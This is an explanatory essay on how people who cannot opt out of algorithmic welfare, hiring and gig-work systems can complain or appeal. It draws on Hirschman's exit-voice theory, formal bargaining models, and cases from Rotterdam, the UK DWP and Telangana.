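# Complaint and appeal channels for people subject to AI systems they cannot leave

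## Exit, voice and the people who cannot leave

Complaint and appeal channels let people object to a decision about them, or to the system behind it, and try to change it. Public agencies and companies now use AI models to help decide whose benefits to check, which job applicants to interview and which couriers get work. Many of the people these models judge cannot go elsewhere, as an unhappy shopper can, so complaining is their main way to get a mistake corrected.

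Pepita Ceelie is one of them. She lives on benefits in Hoek van Holland, which is part of Rotterdam. In 2021 the city's fraud investigators opened a case on her because a machine-learning model had ranked her as high risk. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing, just as they had found none in 2015.

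For the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), reporters obtained the model from the city and rebuilt it, and Ceelie typed in her own details. The model used 315 factors to calculate a score, with scores closer to 1 meaning higher risk. An imaginary average claimant scored 0.3483. Ceelie's score rose from a little over 0.4 to 0.5123 when the sex was changed from male to female, rose again when her divorce was added, and ended at 0.643. She had no access to any of this during the investigation. Auditors found in 2021 that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, and the city then stopped using it.

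Ceelie was an affected person, someone whose life changes because of a system's output, whether or not they use the system. Rotterdam was the operator, the body that applied the model to people. The consulting firm Accenture was the original developer, and the city took over that work in 2018.

### Hirschman's two responses

The usual terms for her position come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can exit, by leaving it or refusing to deal with it further, or they can use voice. Susan Helper quotes Hirschman's definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs. Both a private letter and a street protest count. Loyalty is the attachment that, in Hirschman's words, "holds exit at bay and activates voice" (quoted in Frey and Schneider's *Effective Voice*,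 2020).

Hirschman developed the theory while trying to explain why the Nigerian state railway's service was getting worse despite competition from lorries, which carried the same goods over the same long distances. The state covered the railway's losses, so losing customers did the managers little harm and, contrary to ordinary economic reasoning, did not push them to improve. Competition also reduced the pressure from complaints, because the shippers who moved to lorries were the ones who cared most about good service and would have complained the most had they stayed.

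Closing the exit can therefore help, because a public that cannot leave keeps its most demanding members. But the railway example also suggests the opposite, since managers who can ignore lost customers because somebody else pays can presumably ignore letters too. Much of the disagreement about complaint starts with this conflict, and the formal models that later writers built on Hirschman's idea depend largely on whether a complaint must be backed by a threat to leave.

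In a 1980 article with the same main title as his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman judged that the book had been too timid in its case for voice. Customers who complain give the provider detailed information, while those who leave silently give almost none. Hirschman thought this information matters most when the provider does not yet know how to do the job well, as in day care for small children. Scoring people for welfare fraud seems to be another such job. The agency learns nothing from a claimant who quietly gives up, but it learns something about whom it is investigating when a claimant writes in to explain that the money in question was a birthday present.

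Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. If a complaint changes a general rule, everyone under the rule benefits, including those who kept quiet. Hirschman saw this as a constant temptation to leave the work to others.

### Four ways of being unable to leave

"Cannot leave" covers several situations, and they give the operator different reasons to listen.

The plainest reason people cannot leave is that the law gives one body a monopoly on paying a given benefit, collecting a given tax or policing a given street. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which is responsible for most British benefits, used a model on requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. That one model profiled around a million people in a single year, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at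 Risk*.

Claimants can stop claiming, but some depend on the money. Imane (not her real name), a mother of three in Rotterdam, told the reporters she would do anything to get off benefits, but back pain and dizziness made it hard to find and keep a job. When an investigation in 2019 cost her a month's payments, she could pay only her rent and borrowed food from neighbours. Unlike leaving the railway, giving up a claim saves the agency money, so this kind of exit puts no pressure on it.

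Economic dependence is a weaker constraint on leaving. A courier or driver who works through an app may log off at any time, but loses that week's income. Hirschman conceded in the later article that the book had understated what people lose by leaving. A firm that has spent time and money teaching a supplier its needs loses that investment if it switches. Similarly, a courier who changes platforms loses the benefit of two years of good ratings if the ratings do not carry over. In this case the operator does lose something when people leave, at least if many leave at once.

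In other cases somebody else chose the system. A job applicant does not pick the employer's screening software, and the party that could switch to a better product is the employer. The Indian state of Telangana supplies a stark example, which the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) documents. The state bought a system called Samagra Vedika from the company Posidex to check who qualified for subsidised food. It searches up to 30 government databases for records that seem to belong to the same person. It matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to the car of one Syed Hyder Ali, and the state refused his wife, Bismillah Bee, a food card because car owners do not qualify. Bee had never dealt with Posidex. When journalists asked for the source code, the state's IT department refused on the ground that the company had rights over it. (Bee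 was also facing a legal monopoly. The situations overlap.)

Last, a system may be so widespread that no alternative remains. Hirschman described a market in which customers move back and forth between equally bad suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them learns that people are unhappy. Job applicants would face something similar if every employer in a trade used the same screening model, because they would get the same score wherever they applied. This is a projection from Hirschman's argument, and the other three situations are far better documented.

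### The channels, from nearest to farthest

A complaint channel is any route that takes an affected person's objection to someone with power over the decision or the system. The table starts with the channels closest to the operator. Their exact powers vary by country.

| Channel | Who hears the objection | What they can usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal complaint | The operator's own staff | Explain, apologise, correct the record |
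| Human review | An employee who looks at the decision again | Replace the decision |
| Grievance mechanism | A body that the organisation complained of has set up or funds | Decide or recommend, within limits the organisation has set |
| Ombudsman | An independent official | Investigate and recommend, usually without power to order |
| Regulator | A public authority for a sector or a kind of right | Investigate a whole practice; sometimes fine or give orders |
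| Court | A judge | Give a binding ruling |
| Public campaign | Journalists, voters, politicians | Apply pressure |

Human review as a complaint channel, which some laws make a right, begins when the affected person objects. Operators often use the phrase for something else, such as a check inside their own process. Rotterdam's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, for example, said that human consultants always assessed the people whom the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits.

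Complaint and appeal channels further from the operator are more independent but slower. Oran, a pseudonym for another Rotterdam claimant, received a monthly loan from a relative. The city treated this as fraud and set out to withhold €6,000 from his benefits. Oran fought the case from 2018 to June 2021, through two court appeals, before the city paid the money back.

Regulators look at practices more than at individuals. The IMA, a British authority, looked into concerns from stakeholders and independent research that machine learning used in handling advance payments disadvantaged certain nationalities (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action.

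All of these routes depend on people knowing what to complain about. Oran had to make a separate request and wait five months to find out that the city had selected him as one of a group of single men, and not through the model. His score did put him in the top 15 percent for risk.

Official statements about AI use can be hard to interpret even when they are accurate. A member of parliament asked the DWP how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year and what share the department had upheld. The UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff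 making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation. A claimant who gets a review letter would need to know the difference to ask the right question.

### Being heard and being obeyed

Most of the channels in the table let people speak without obliging anyone to act. Frey and Schneider, who study how online communities govern themselves, call this affective voice, which expresses a view and tries to influence listeners, as in a debate. They define effective voice, such as a vote, as voice that "brings about a binding effect according to transparent processes".

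They study online groups whose members have roughly equal standing, so the distinction needs some care when applied to a welfare office. They do note that between citizens and states, or customers and companies, voice is mostly affective and brings redress only when the people in charge decide to listen. A court judgment is the clearest case of effective voice in the table. An ombudsman's recommendation usually falls short of effective voice, however open the investigation.

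Some arrangements may or may not give users effective voice. The French family-benefits agency, Cnaf, has an ethics committee for its algorithms and AI. Associations of benefit users sit on the committee with officials and outside experts, but users have effective voice there only to the extent that the committee can bind the agency.

Frey and Schneider do not rank effective voice above affective voice, and one of their examples shows why. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit had no vote on who ran the company, yet their coordinated revolt brought down its chief executive. A binding decision can also give a person less than it appears to. Maher Bee, another Telangana woman whom the state had refused a food card over a car her family did not own, won in the state's High Court, but the court held only that she was eligible for a card whenever the government next issued new ones.

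### What counts as success

People who say that a complaint system "works" may mean quite different things by it. Four steps keep them apart:

1. A reply: someone with responsibility answers the objection.
2. A corrected case: the person gets the right decision, or compensation.
3. A changed rule or model: the operator treats later cases differently.
4. Fewer errors afterwards: the change does what it was meant to do.

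A complaint can lead to individual redress, where a case is corrected, or to institutional change, where a rule or model is changed. The only way to tell whether an institutional change was worthwhile is to count the errors that follow it.

An operator can stop at any of these steps. Bismillah Bee, with help from a charity, traced the real owner of the car and took the proof to the officials. They agreed that the algorithm had made an error but still refused her a food card, saying that her family's income was too high. The reporters found that claim to be untrue.

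The British claimant in Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) got further. "Jane", who is 64, complained about wrong advice during a review of her Universal Credit claim, and the Independent Case Examiner, which takes complaints the DWP has failed to resolve, awarded her an apology and £250. The department had by then a clear enough rule, that at least six months should pass between reviews. It began a new review of Jane's claim within three months of the last one, apologised when she objected, and restarted the review the following March, although her doctor had told it of her belief that the reviews were damaging her mental health. That review ended in May 2026 and another began on 12 November, again too soon. Later that month the examiner upheld a second complaint, over her ignored requests to speak to the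 welfare team, and recommended another apology and £100. The same day the department told her that she would face no more reviews. So Jane collected replies, payments and in the end a promise, while the practice she objected to went on around her. (Her case is not evidence about the AI model, which the department was still testing that month.)

A mass correction can also leave the system in place. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to carry out field checks on about 1.9 million cancelled food cards. About 492,000 people applied. By July the state had processed 205,734 of those applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent, though it had earlier put one common kind of mismatch at under five percent. No one knows what the approval rate would be among the people who never applied. Telangana later used the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana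 employs same tech to issue new ration cards*.

When an agency changes its model, it is hard to tell why. Cnaf has run a new model since the start of 2026 and published the source code of its current algorithm on 15 January. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) recounts that campaigners were challenging Cnaf's scoring of claimants before France's highest administrative court at the time. The timing suggests that the challenge influenced Cnaf, but it proves little. The cause is clearer in Rotterdam, which paused its model after the Rotterdam Court of Audit examined it, not because a claimant complained.

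It is hardest to show that errors have fallen. Rotterdam issued 2,400 benefit penalties in 2019 and 749 in 2021, and a lawyer who handles appeals there said fewer people were coming to her with complaints. But the city had also relaxed its rules on gifts from family and on adults sharing a home, so some conduct it used to penalize had become legal. To find out whether the city was making fewer mistakes, someone would have to count wrong decisions before and after the change. The auditors criticized Rotterdam for, among other things, never checking whether its algorithms did better than the human systems they replaced.

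## The view that complaints need a threat to leave

Hirschman thought that voice matters most where people cannot easily leave. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) come close to the opposite conclusion in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*. They model his scheme as a two-player game in which an institution gives way to a complaint only if the person might really leave and the institution would lose enough as a result. If they are right, a claimant like Pepita Ceelie has little leverage however good the complaint form is, and she needs somewhere else to go.

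### The game

Clark and colleagues write about a government and a citizen, but the same game fits a benefits office and a claimant, or a delivery platform and a courier. It begins after the institution has taken something from the person, such as a payment. The authors set the value of this benefit at 1 and measure everything else against it, so if the benefit is €200, then 0.2 stands for €40. The other quantities are:

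- E, what the person gets by leaving. Staying and putting up with the loss counts as 0, so leaving is worthwhile only if E is above 0.
- c, what it costs the person to complain. This is always above 0 and covers time and effort, as well as any punishment that follows.
- L, what the institution gains from keeping the person, such as political support, future taxes or future work. This is also above 0.

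The person moves first and can leave, stay and say nothing, or complain. After a complaint the institution either returns the benefit or ignores her, and if it ignores her she decides whether to leave or stay. (Clark and colleagues call staying "loyalty", and admit that the word is a euphemism.) The game can end in five ways:

| What happens | The person gets | The institution gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
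| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| She complains and it gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, it ignores her, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, it ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Each player looks ahead to what the other will do, so the analysis starts from the last move and works backwards. A person the institution has ignored has already spent c, so c no longer affects her choice. She leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays.

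The institution knows this. If it expects her to leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. If it expects her to stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and L by giving way, so ignoring her is better by 1, however large L is.

Her first move depends on how she expects the institution to respond. If she expects it to ignore her, she would lose c by complaining and gain nothing, so she leaves or keeps quiet. If she expects it to give way, she complains if 1 − c is at least E. The institution therefore gives way to a complaint only if E is above 0 and L is above 1.

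Suppose L = 3, c = 0.2 and E = 0.3. If the institution ignored her complaint, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.2. The institution gets 3 by giving way and 1 by ignoring her, so it gives way. Complaining is worth 0.8 to her and leaving at once only 0.3, so she complains and gets her benefit back.

If E is −0.5 instead and the other values stay the same, she would stay even if the institution ignored her complaint, because leaving would bring her −0.7 and staying −0.2. The institution would get 4 by ignoring her and 3 by giving way, so she expects to be ignored and doesn't complain.

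The institution values the person just as much in both cases. Even if L were 300, she would still get nothing, because she cannot leave and the institution keeps her whatever it does.

A way out is not enough by itself either. If L is 0.5, the institution would rather have the benefit than the person, and someone with E = 0.3 leaves without complaining. If L is 3 and E is 0.9, the institution would give way to a complaint, but she still leaves at once because she gets 0.9 by leaving and would get only 0.8 by complaining. Clark and colleagues call it tragic when wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform send their children to a private one.

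### What silence means

In this game, people who cannot leave keep quiet because a complaint would achieve nothing. So an operator cannot show that a scoring model works well by citing the low number of complaints from benefit claimants.

People with a lot of power may be quiet too. In a longer version of the game, Clark and colleagues add an opening move in which the institution decides whether to take the benefit. An institution that depends on people who can leave does not take it, because it would have to give the benefit back or lose them. These people get their way without complaining, so a count of complaints would not show their influence.

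The paper's main example is East Germany. Most observers had thought its government stable and fairly independent of its citizens, who seldom protested. Then in May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out, and people protested in the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The ruling party gave in and opened the Berlin Wall.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because protest was also becoming safer, and either change could have led East Germans to protest. Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, points out that the Soviet Union had not intervened in Poland and Hungary earlier that year, which may have persuaded East Germans that protesting was less risky.

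Better evidence comes from American workplaces. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal anti-discrimination law. They reasoned that workers who were less able to afford losing their jobs would report only the more serious or clear-cut cases, so more harassment would go unreported and the agency would find merit in a larger share of charges.

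North Carolina provided a test when it cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum payment period from 26 weeks to 20. The share of harassment charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30 percent relative to comparison states. Anonymous Google searches about workplace sexual harassment also rose with unemployment, while the number of formal charges barely changed.

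So people do seem to complain less when leaving gets harder, assuming the harassment itself did not become more severe for some other reason. But Dahl and Knepper attribute the silence to workers' fear of being fired for complaining, and they measure who files a charge. They do not test whether employers give in more readily to workers who could leave, which is the central claim of the game.

### A penalty in place of a threat

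In the basic game, nobody complains without expecting to win, but real people who cannot leave do complain, and many of them lose. Clark and colleagues attribute much of this to mistakes: people wrongly think that the government values their loyalty, or that they can convince it they might leave. That does not explain the case of Oran, the Rotterdam claimant who got his money back after two court appeals, because the game does not include courts.

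Clark and colleagues' article does not include the following addition to the model. Suppose an outsider penalizes the institution by P if it ignores a complaint, but not if it gives way. If the person cannot leave, the institution now gets 1 + L − P from ignoring her and still gets L from giving way, so it gives way if P is above 1.

For the person from before, with E = −0.5, a penalty of 1.5 reduces what the institution gets by ignoring her from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 it gets by giving way. She complains because 0.8 is better than 0, and she gets the benefit back even though she still has nowhere to go.

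Penalties are rarely certain. If an institution faces a penalty with probability q and decides based on the expected penalty, it will give way only if qP is above 1, where P is the penalty divided by what the institution gains from ignoring the complaint. If it is penalized for one in ten of the complaints it ignores, the penalty must be more than ten times that gain. Whether real fines and rulings come close to that is an empirical question.

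The penalty works because it depends on the answer. Suppose instead that every complaint lowers the institution's payoff by 2, through staff time and bad publicity, however the institution replies. Ignoring the same person then brings 4 − 2 = 2 and giving way brings 3 − 2 = 1, so ignoring her is still better by 1. For this reason, Clark and colleagues leave the institution's loss from facing a complaint out of their basic game. A newspaper story about a complaint works as a penalty if the editor would drop it once the institution gave way, but not if it will appear anyway.

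The penalty may also depend on the person taking a further step, such as suing. Suppose a court would return her benefit half the time, and going to court would cost her 0.6 of the benefit's value. She would lose 0.1 on average by suing, so she will not sue, and an institution that knows this can ignore her. A threat to sue, like a threat to leave, has to be believable.

Even a penalty that works every time may correct only individual cases. Suppose a rule wrongly takes 1 from each of 100 people who cannot leave. Ten of them complain, and the penalty is high enough that the institution repays all ten, but it still keeps 90. The cost of facing complaints does matter here, because the institution can avoid it by dropping the rule. But dropping the rule would save money only if the ten complaints cost more than 9 each on top of the repayments. Otherwise the rule stays, even though everyone who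 complains gets redress.

### When people bargain as a group

Gehlbach's model is older than Clark and colleagues' and deals with members of an organisation who may band together. The leaders choose how to divide a total of 1 between themselves and the members. If the members leave, they get *a* and the leaders get *b*. Because *a* + *b* is less than 1, leaving wastes some of what the two sides could have shared.

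The leaders make members who have not organised a take-it-or-leave-it offer of *a*, just enough to keep them. Organising lets members bargain but lowers their payoff by *w*. Gehlbach assumes that the two sides then split evenly whatever they save by avoiding a departure, which gives the members (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 before subtracting *w*. They organise if this exceeds *a* by more than *w*, so *w* must be below (1 − *a* − *b*)/2.

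Let *a*, *b* and *w* all be 0.2. Unorganised members get 0.2 and organised ones 0.5, so organising is worth the cost. If *a* rises to 0.6, members would get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 with it, and the extra 0.1 no longer covers the cost. A better exit gives organised members more but reduces their reason to organise. Gehlbach uses this to reconcile Hirschman's fear that easy exit weakens voice with the common observation that people who can leave have more influence.

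People also have less reason to organise when the leaders would lose little if they left. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, organising again adds only 0.1. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s who quietly accepted long delays in their wages. Many worked for firms that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving.

People with a poor exit do better in this model than in Clark and colleagues'. Even if *a* is 0, organised members get 0.4 when *b* is 0.2, because the leaders also lose if talks break down and everyone walks out. But the members must be able to walk out together. Couriers can do this by all logging off at dinner time, while people living on benefits can hardly all stop claiming.

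Leaders in the model always want it to be harder for people to organise. They have reasons both for and against closing exits, because people who cannot leave can be satisfied with less but are more likely to organise. East Germany encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate to the West while making protest at home dangerous. An operator that offered a human caseworker only to its most persistent complainants would be doing something similar on a small scale.

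### Creating somewhere to go

If influence comes from being able to leave, one response is to give more people that ability. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, argues that democracies should treat rights and capacities for exit as central to their design, as they do votes and voice. Warren thinks exit can be an easy and effective form of power, particularly for people who have no voice, and expects it to discipline monopolies and encourage voice. School vouchers, for example, let parents who could not afford to leave a bad school take public money to another one.

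For people subject to AI systems, an exit of this kind might be a right to opt out of automated scoring, the option of having a human make the decision, or a second provider. All of these raise E. But in Clark and colleagues' game, a complaint works only if the institution would also lose more from the person's departure than it gained from her.

An opt-out or a human route may fail on that count. Suppose an agency has wrongly withheld €1,000 from a claimant, and a caseworker's decision costs it €60 more than an automated one. If she threatens to leave the automated route, the agency stands to lose only 0.06 of what it withheld, far below 1. The caseworker might still notice the mistake and pay her, but then the human route has worked as an appeal, and the model continues to score everyone else.

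A second provider puts more pressure on the first if the funding moves with the person. A company that runs a job-placement scheme for the state would notice if it lost a fee each time a client moved to a competitor. It would notice much less if it had a waiting list, since the next client would bring the same fee. The client also gains little by moving if the competitor uses the same model. It is hard to see how a second provider could work at all for policing or checks on benefit fraud.

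An exit can also be so attractive that people leave instead of complaining. With c = 0.2, people complain if E is between 0 and 0.8 and leave if it is higher. Those who leave may be the most demanding, like the shippers who gave up on the Nigerian railway. Making complaints easier keeps more people complaining, since if c falls to 0.05, they complain until E reaches 0.95. The complaint channel therefore still needs attention even when people have exits.

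### What the models take for granted

The basic game assumes that both sides know everything that matters, including whether the person could leave. When Clark and colleagues relax this assumption, they find that uncertainty can help people who cannot leave. If the institution cannot tell which complainants might leave, it may answer all of them to avoid losing those who would. With L = 3, this is its better choice if more than a third of complainants could leave. They conclude that people with no exit should be careful not to reveal it. This advice is hard to follow at a benefits office, where claimants may have to prove that they have little else to live on.

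Perfect information also removes one of the main uses of a complaint, which is to tell the institution something it does not know. The institution in the game took the benefit deliberately, so it already knows what it did. Hirschman had in mind organisations that get worse by accident and whose managers would want to know. Many errors by AI models are presumably accidental too, and a letter explaining one is useful to the agency whether or not the claimant can leave.

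Critics also object to the assumption of a fixed sum, in which the institution gains exactly what the person loses. This fits a payment that an agency wrongly withholds, but not a long and fruitless investigation like Ceelie's. If a mistake also costs the institution money, ignoring the complaint is no longer the better choice, and pointing out the mistake may be enough.

The threat to leave, or some penalty in its place, matters most where an institution benefits from its error. Officials in Telangana admitted the error in Bismillah Bee's case but still refused her a food card. Their motives are unknown, but information alone was plainly not enough to get her the card.

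The last assumption is that people can act together. Clark and colleagues say they study power where people have no difficulty doing so or have already overcome it. Gehlbach likewise assumes that people manage to organise whenever it would benefit them, and lists this among the things later models should improve.

The omission is larger than it seems because Clark and colleagues count voting against a government as a form of exit. Claimants who cannot leave the benefits system could therefore still threaten a minister with the loss of their votes if enough of them acted together. Neither model explains how such a group would form, and other political scientists reply that people often band together because they have no way out.

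## The view that people who cannot leave gain force together

On the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, a political scientist replied to Clark and colleagues, and to Warren, that having no way out is one reason people organise. If so, Pepita Ceelie, who cannot leave, is powerless only while she complains alone.

### Why having no way out might help

Hirschman saw that people are tempted to leave the work to others, and organisers still have to overcome this. The critic replies that in many campaigns joining is a small burden if most people take part, and the effort is wasted only if few do. Each person's decision then depends on what she expects the others to do, so the same group may end up with almost everybody taking part or almost nobody.

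Suppose ten claimants are deciding whether to protest. One will protest whatever the others do, the second will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second claimant will instead join only once two people are protesting, the protest stops at one person, although the other nine claimants are as willing to protest as before.

Now suppose the office cuts everybody's payments, and each claimant now needs one fewer person to have joined before being willing to join. The second and third claimants join the first, and the rest follow.

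Shocks like this should work best on people who cannot escape them individually. The critic's example is a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. People need water and cannot find a cheaper supply by themselves, so their only remedy is to get the increase reversed. Petrol price rises have often led to protests. People who stay for years in one neighbourhood or workplace also make friends whose example can persuade them to take part, though these ties weaken where people come and go.

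None of this explains why the institution would give in. The critic concedes that in Clark and colleagues' basic game, even an organised group needs a threat, such as voting the government out. But that game assumes that the government knows everything and gains whatever the citizen loses. A dictator who does not know how much people will tolerate might double the price of water, then triple it, and stop at the first signs of organising. A small protest can therefore change the policy long before it could remove him from power.

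Rulers also share some interests with the people they rule. A king who taxes peasants until they eat their seed corn will collect little the next year. The critic points to agricultural societies in which rulers were more likely to set up local and national councils when they found it hard to judge how much tax people could pay.

The critic combines the two routes to influence in a single curve, which runs from free exit to no exit:

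| Cost of leaving | What most unhappy people do | Pressure on the institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to zero | Leave, or make a believable threat to | High |
| Moderate | Put up with it | Low |
| So high that leaving is impossible | Organise and complain together | High |

The curve dips in the middle because people can stay and say nothing. If they had to choose between leaving and complaining, a fall in one would mean a rise in the other, and the institution would always be under some pressure. The critic offers the curve as theory and calls for experiments and observational studies across the full range of difficulty in leaving.

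If the curve is right, Warren's proposal to give people more exits could backfire, because a poor exit can be worse than none. Suppose a benefits office lets claimants opt out of automated scoring if they accept a three-month wait for a caseworker. Claimants with savings could take the offer, and they may be the ones who would have organised a campaign. Everyone else would still face automated scoring, with fewer allies.

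The curve also assumes that the burden of complaining is modest and fixed, which is often untrue for people who cannot leave. The American workers in Dahl and Knepper's study, for instance, had reason to fear losing their jobs. Warren expects people with little education, organisation or time to fall silent when they cannot leave. Desperation may give people a reason to act together but also make them afraid to act first.

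### Airlines, telephones and doctors

The nearest large test comes from air travel. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) collected the tweets that people in the United States and elsewhere sent to or about seven major American airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. They had about 3.9 million after removing retweets and messages about other things, such as sports arenas named after airlines. They matched tweets to 82 American cities using the home towns that some people listed in their Twitter profiles.

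For each airline, city and day, the study compared the number of tweets with the number of flights that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled. Comparing airlines in the same city on the same day kept disruptions that affected all of them, such as a snowstorm, from distorting the result. The study then checked whether the same drop in punctuality produced more tweets where the airline ran a larger share of the city's flights and was therefore harder to avoid.

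The Rotman School of Management, where the three authors work, announced that the same drop produced about 50 percent more complaints where the airline was dominant. The main estimates in the 2017 paper are larger. Compared with airlines that had under 15 percent of a city's flights, the response was about 85 percent stronger for those with 30 to 50 percent and more than twice as strong for those with over half. The *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* repeats the comparison on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the differences to about 40 and 100 percent. The response was stronger for dominant airlines in all three sets of figures, but how much stronger depends on the method.

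The airlines replied publicly to 21.4 percent of all tweets, and to 34.7 percent of those that included the airline's Twitter name. These figures exclude US Airways, which had closed its account before the replies were collected. An airline was more likely to answer customers who mentioned its frequent-flyer programme or came from cities where it had a large share of flights.

At first sight this supports the critic, since people with fewer alternatives complained more and got more replies. But Gans and colleagues explain the result by the threat to leave. In their model a customer complains, the airline offers something to make up for the problem, and a customer who gets nothing switches for good. The most the airline will offer is

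δ(p − c) / (1 − δ(1 − s)),

where p − c is its profit on each trip, s is the chance that a trip goes wrong, and δ is how much it values the next trip relative to this one.

If δ is 0.9 and s is 0.1, the airline will offer up to about 4.7 times its profit per trip. If that profit is $1, the offer cannot exceed $4.74, so a customer who finds complaining as unpleasant as losing $5 will not complain. If weak competition lets the airline make $2 per trip, it can offer up to $9.47, and complaining becomes worthwhile for that customer. Limited competition therefore encourages complaints because each customer is worth more to keep.

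The argument may fail if there is only one airline. A customer who threatened to leave would, in the paper's words, come "crawling back", and the airline would know it. Lederman told the school that complaints might work where there is little competition, "but you have some". Even passengers in Atlanta, where Delta ran more than half the flights, could usually book with another airline. The data therefore don't cover markets with a single airline, where the two views disagree most.

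The passengers also tweeted as individuals, and the study measures complaints and public replies, not whether dominant airlines became more punctual. The economist Amalia Miller raised this issue in *Exits, Tweets and Loyalty* (2016), her slides on an early version of the study, which asked whether voice helps to discipline firms at all.

Evidence from telephone companies points the same way. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found that theory alone could not settle whether more competition means more complaints or fewer. Their data on local telephone service supported Hirschman's conjecture that complaints give way to switching as an industry becomes more competitive. A later version, which Gans and colleagues summarise, used complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. A regulator may be able to penalize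 a company whose customers are stuck, so these complaints need not depend on a threat to leave, but counting them again shows only that people spoke up.

One experiment did include people with no exit. In *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, John and James (2021) asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their doctors' practice had gone from outstanding to poor. They told each person, at random, that there were zero, one or four other practices within five miles. People then rated how likely they were to complain, alone or with other patients.

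The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to either kind of complaint, or to how effective people thought complaining would be, and the sample was large enough to detect fairly small differences. This counts against a simple version of either view. People with no other practice should have been keener on collective action if a lack of exits pushes people towards it, and less keen if people need to be able to threaten to leave.

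John and James say that they have not refuted Hirschman. The survey asked about an imagined practice, which is a mild test because respondents had not lost anything. They also could not see what other patients were planning, so a protest that grows as people watch each other join could not start.

The experiment did show how an institution might keep one from starting. Half the participants read that the practice had acknowledged the decline and promised to improve, and this alone raised their satisfaction by 3.3 points on a ten-point scale.

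### When the system deals with people one by one

A rise in the price of water affects every household at about the same time, and neighbours can compare their bills. But when a model is used to score people for fraud, one person gets a letter and her neighbour does not. Neither may know that a model was involved, so what should bring them together looks like one person's bad luck.

People have nonetheless organised against automated systems. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases of people responding to harm from automated systems they did not control. The paper groups the responses by whether people protect themselves, put pressure on those in charge, or build up their capacity to do either later. It does not rate how well the responses worked, and it probably over-represents successes because its cases come from research,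 news and social media.

One of their clearest cases of institutional change concerns A-levels, the exams that decide many British pupils' university places. In 2020 an algorithm assigned the grades. After protests, the authorities withdrew them and used grades set by teachers. The pupils had no other exam to switch to, which fits the view that people who cannot leave can win together. But they had the unusual advantages of all getting their grades at once, already knowing their classmates, and being able to see that a computed grade had replaced their teachers' judgment. The government also risked losing voters, which Clark and colleagues would count as a threat to leave.

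People on benefits seldom have those advantages, and their first difficulty is finding each other. Food couriers in China found each other through online groups, where they shared ways of coping with the delivery platforms. Some couriers ignored the app's suggested routes and took shortcuts they knew. This helped them but didn't change the app, and DeVrio and colleagues think such self-protection is limited because it works within the system's own rules. They give the example of people who manipulated their scores on the travel site Booking.com to correct misleading hotel ratings, but could not rate a hotel below 2.5 because the site's formula did not allow it.

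Lawyers, unions and charities can also bring together people who would never have met, as lawyers did in the litigation over Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme.

People who have found each other still need to work out whether they have the same problem. This was easy for Twitter users who suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping was racially biased. Anyone could post a picture with two faces, see which one the software kept, and show others the result. DeVrio and colleagues report that users tested the cropping together and that Twitter reconsidered and changed how it used the software.

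Rotterdam's claimants had no such test and could not tell whether the model had flagged them. A meeting of people under investigation there would have included some whom the model had flagged and others, like Oran, whom officials had chosen in other ways. They might have agreed that the city had treated them badly but been wrong about why.

To identify the reason, people may need data about others who never complained. Suppose a model flags 15 percent of women and 10 percent of men. A group of flagged people only cannot discover this, because it does not know how many women and men the model did not flag. The group would need the results of nearly 700 women and 700 men chosen at random to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few claimants' groups could collect that many by asking around. The operator already has the figures,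 so workers sometimes organise first to obtain data, as French Uber drivers did when they complained together.

### Changing the data together

Some groups try to change a system's behavior directly, by coordinating changes to the data they supply. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, agreed to turn off their apps at the same time. The software treated this as a shortage of drivers, and fares went up.

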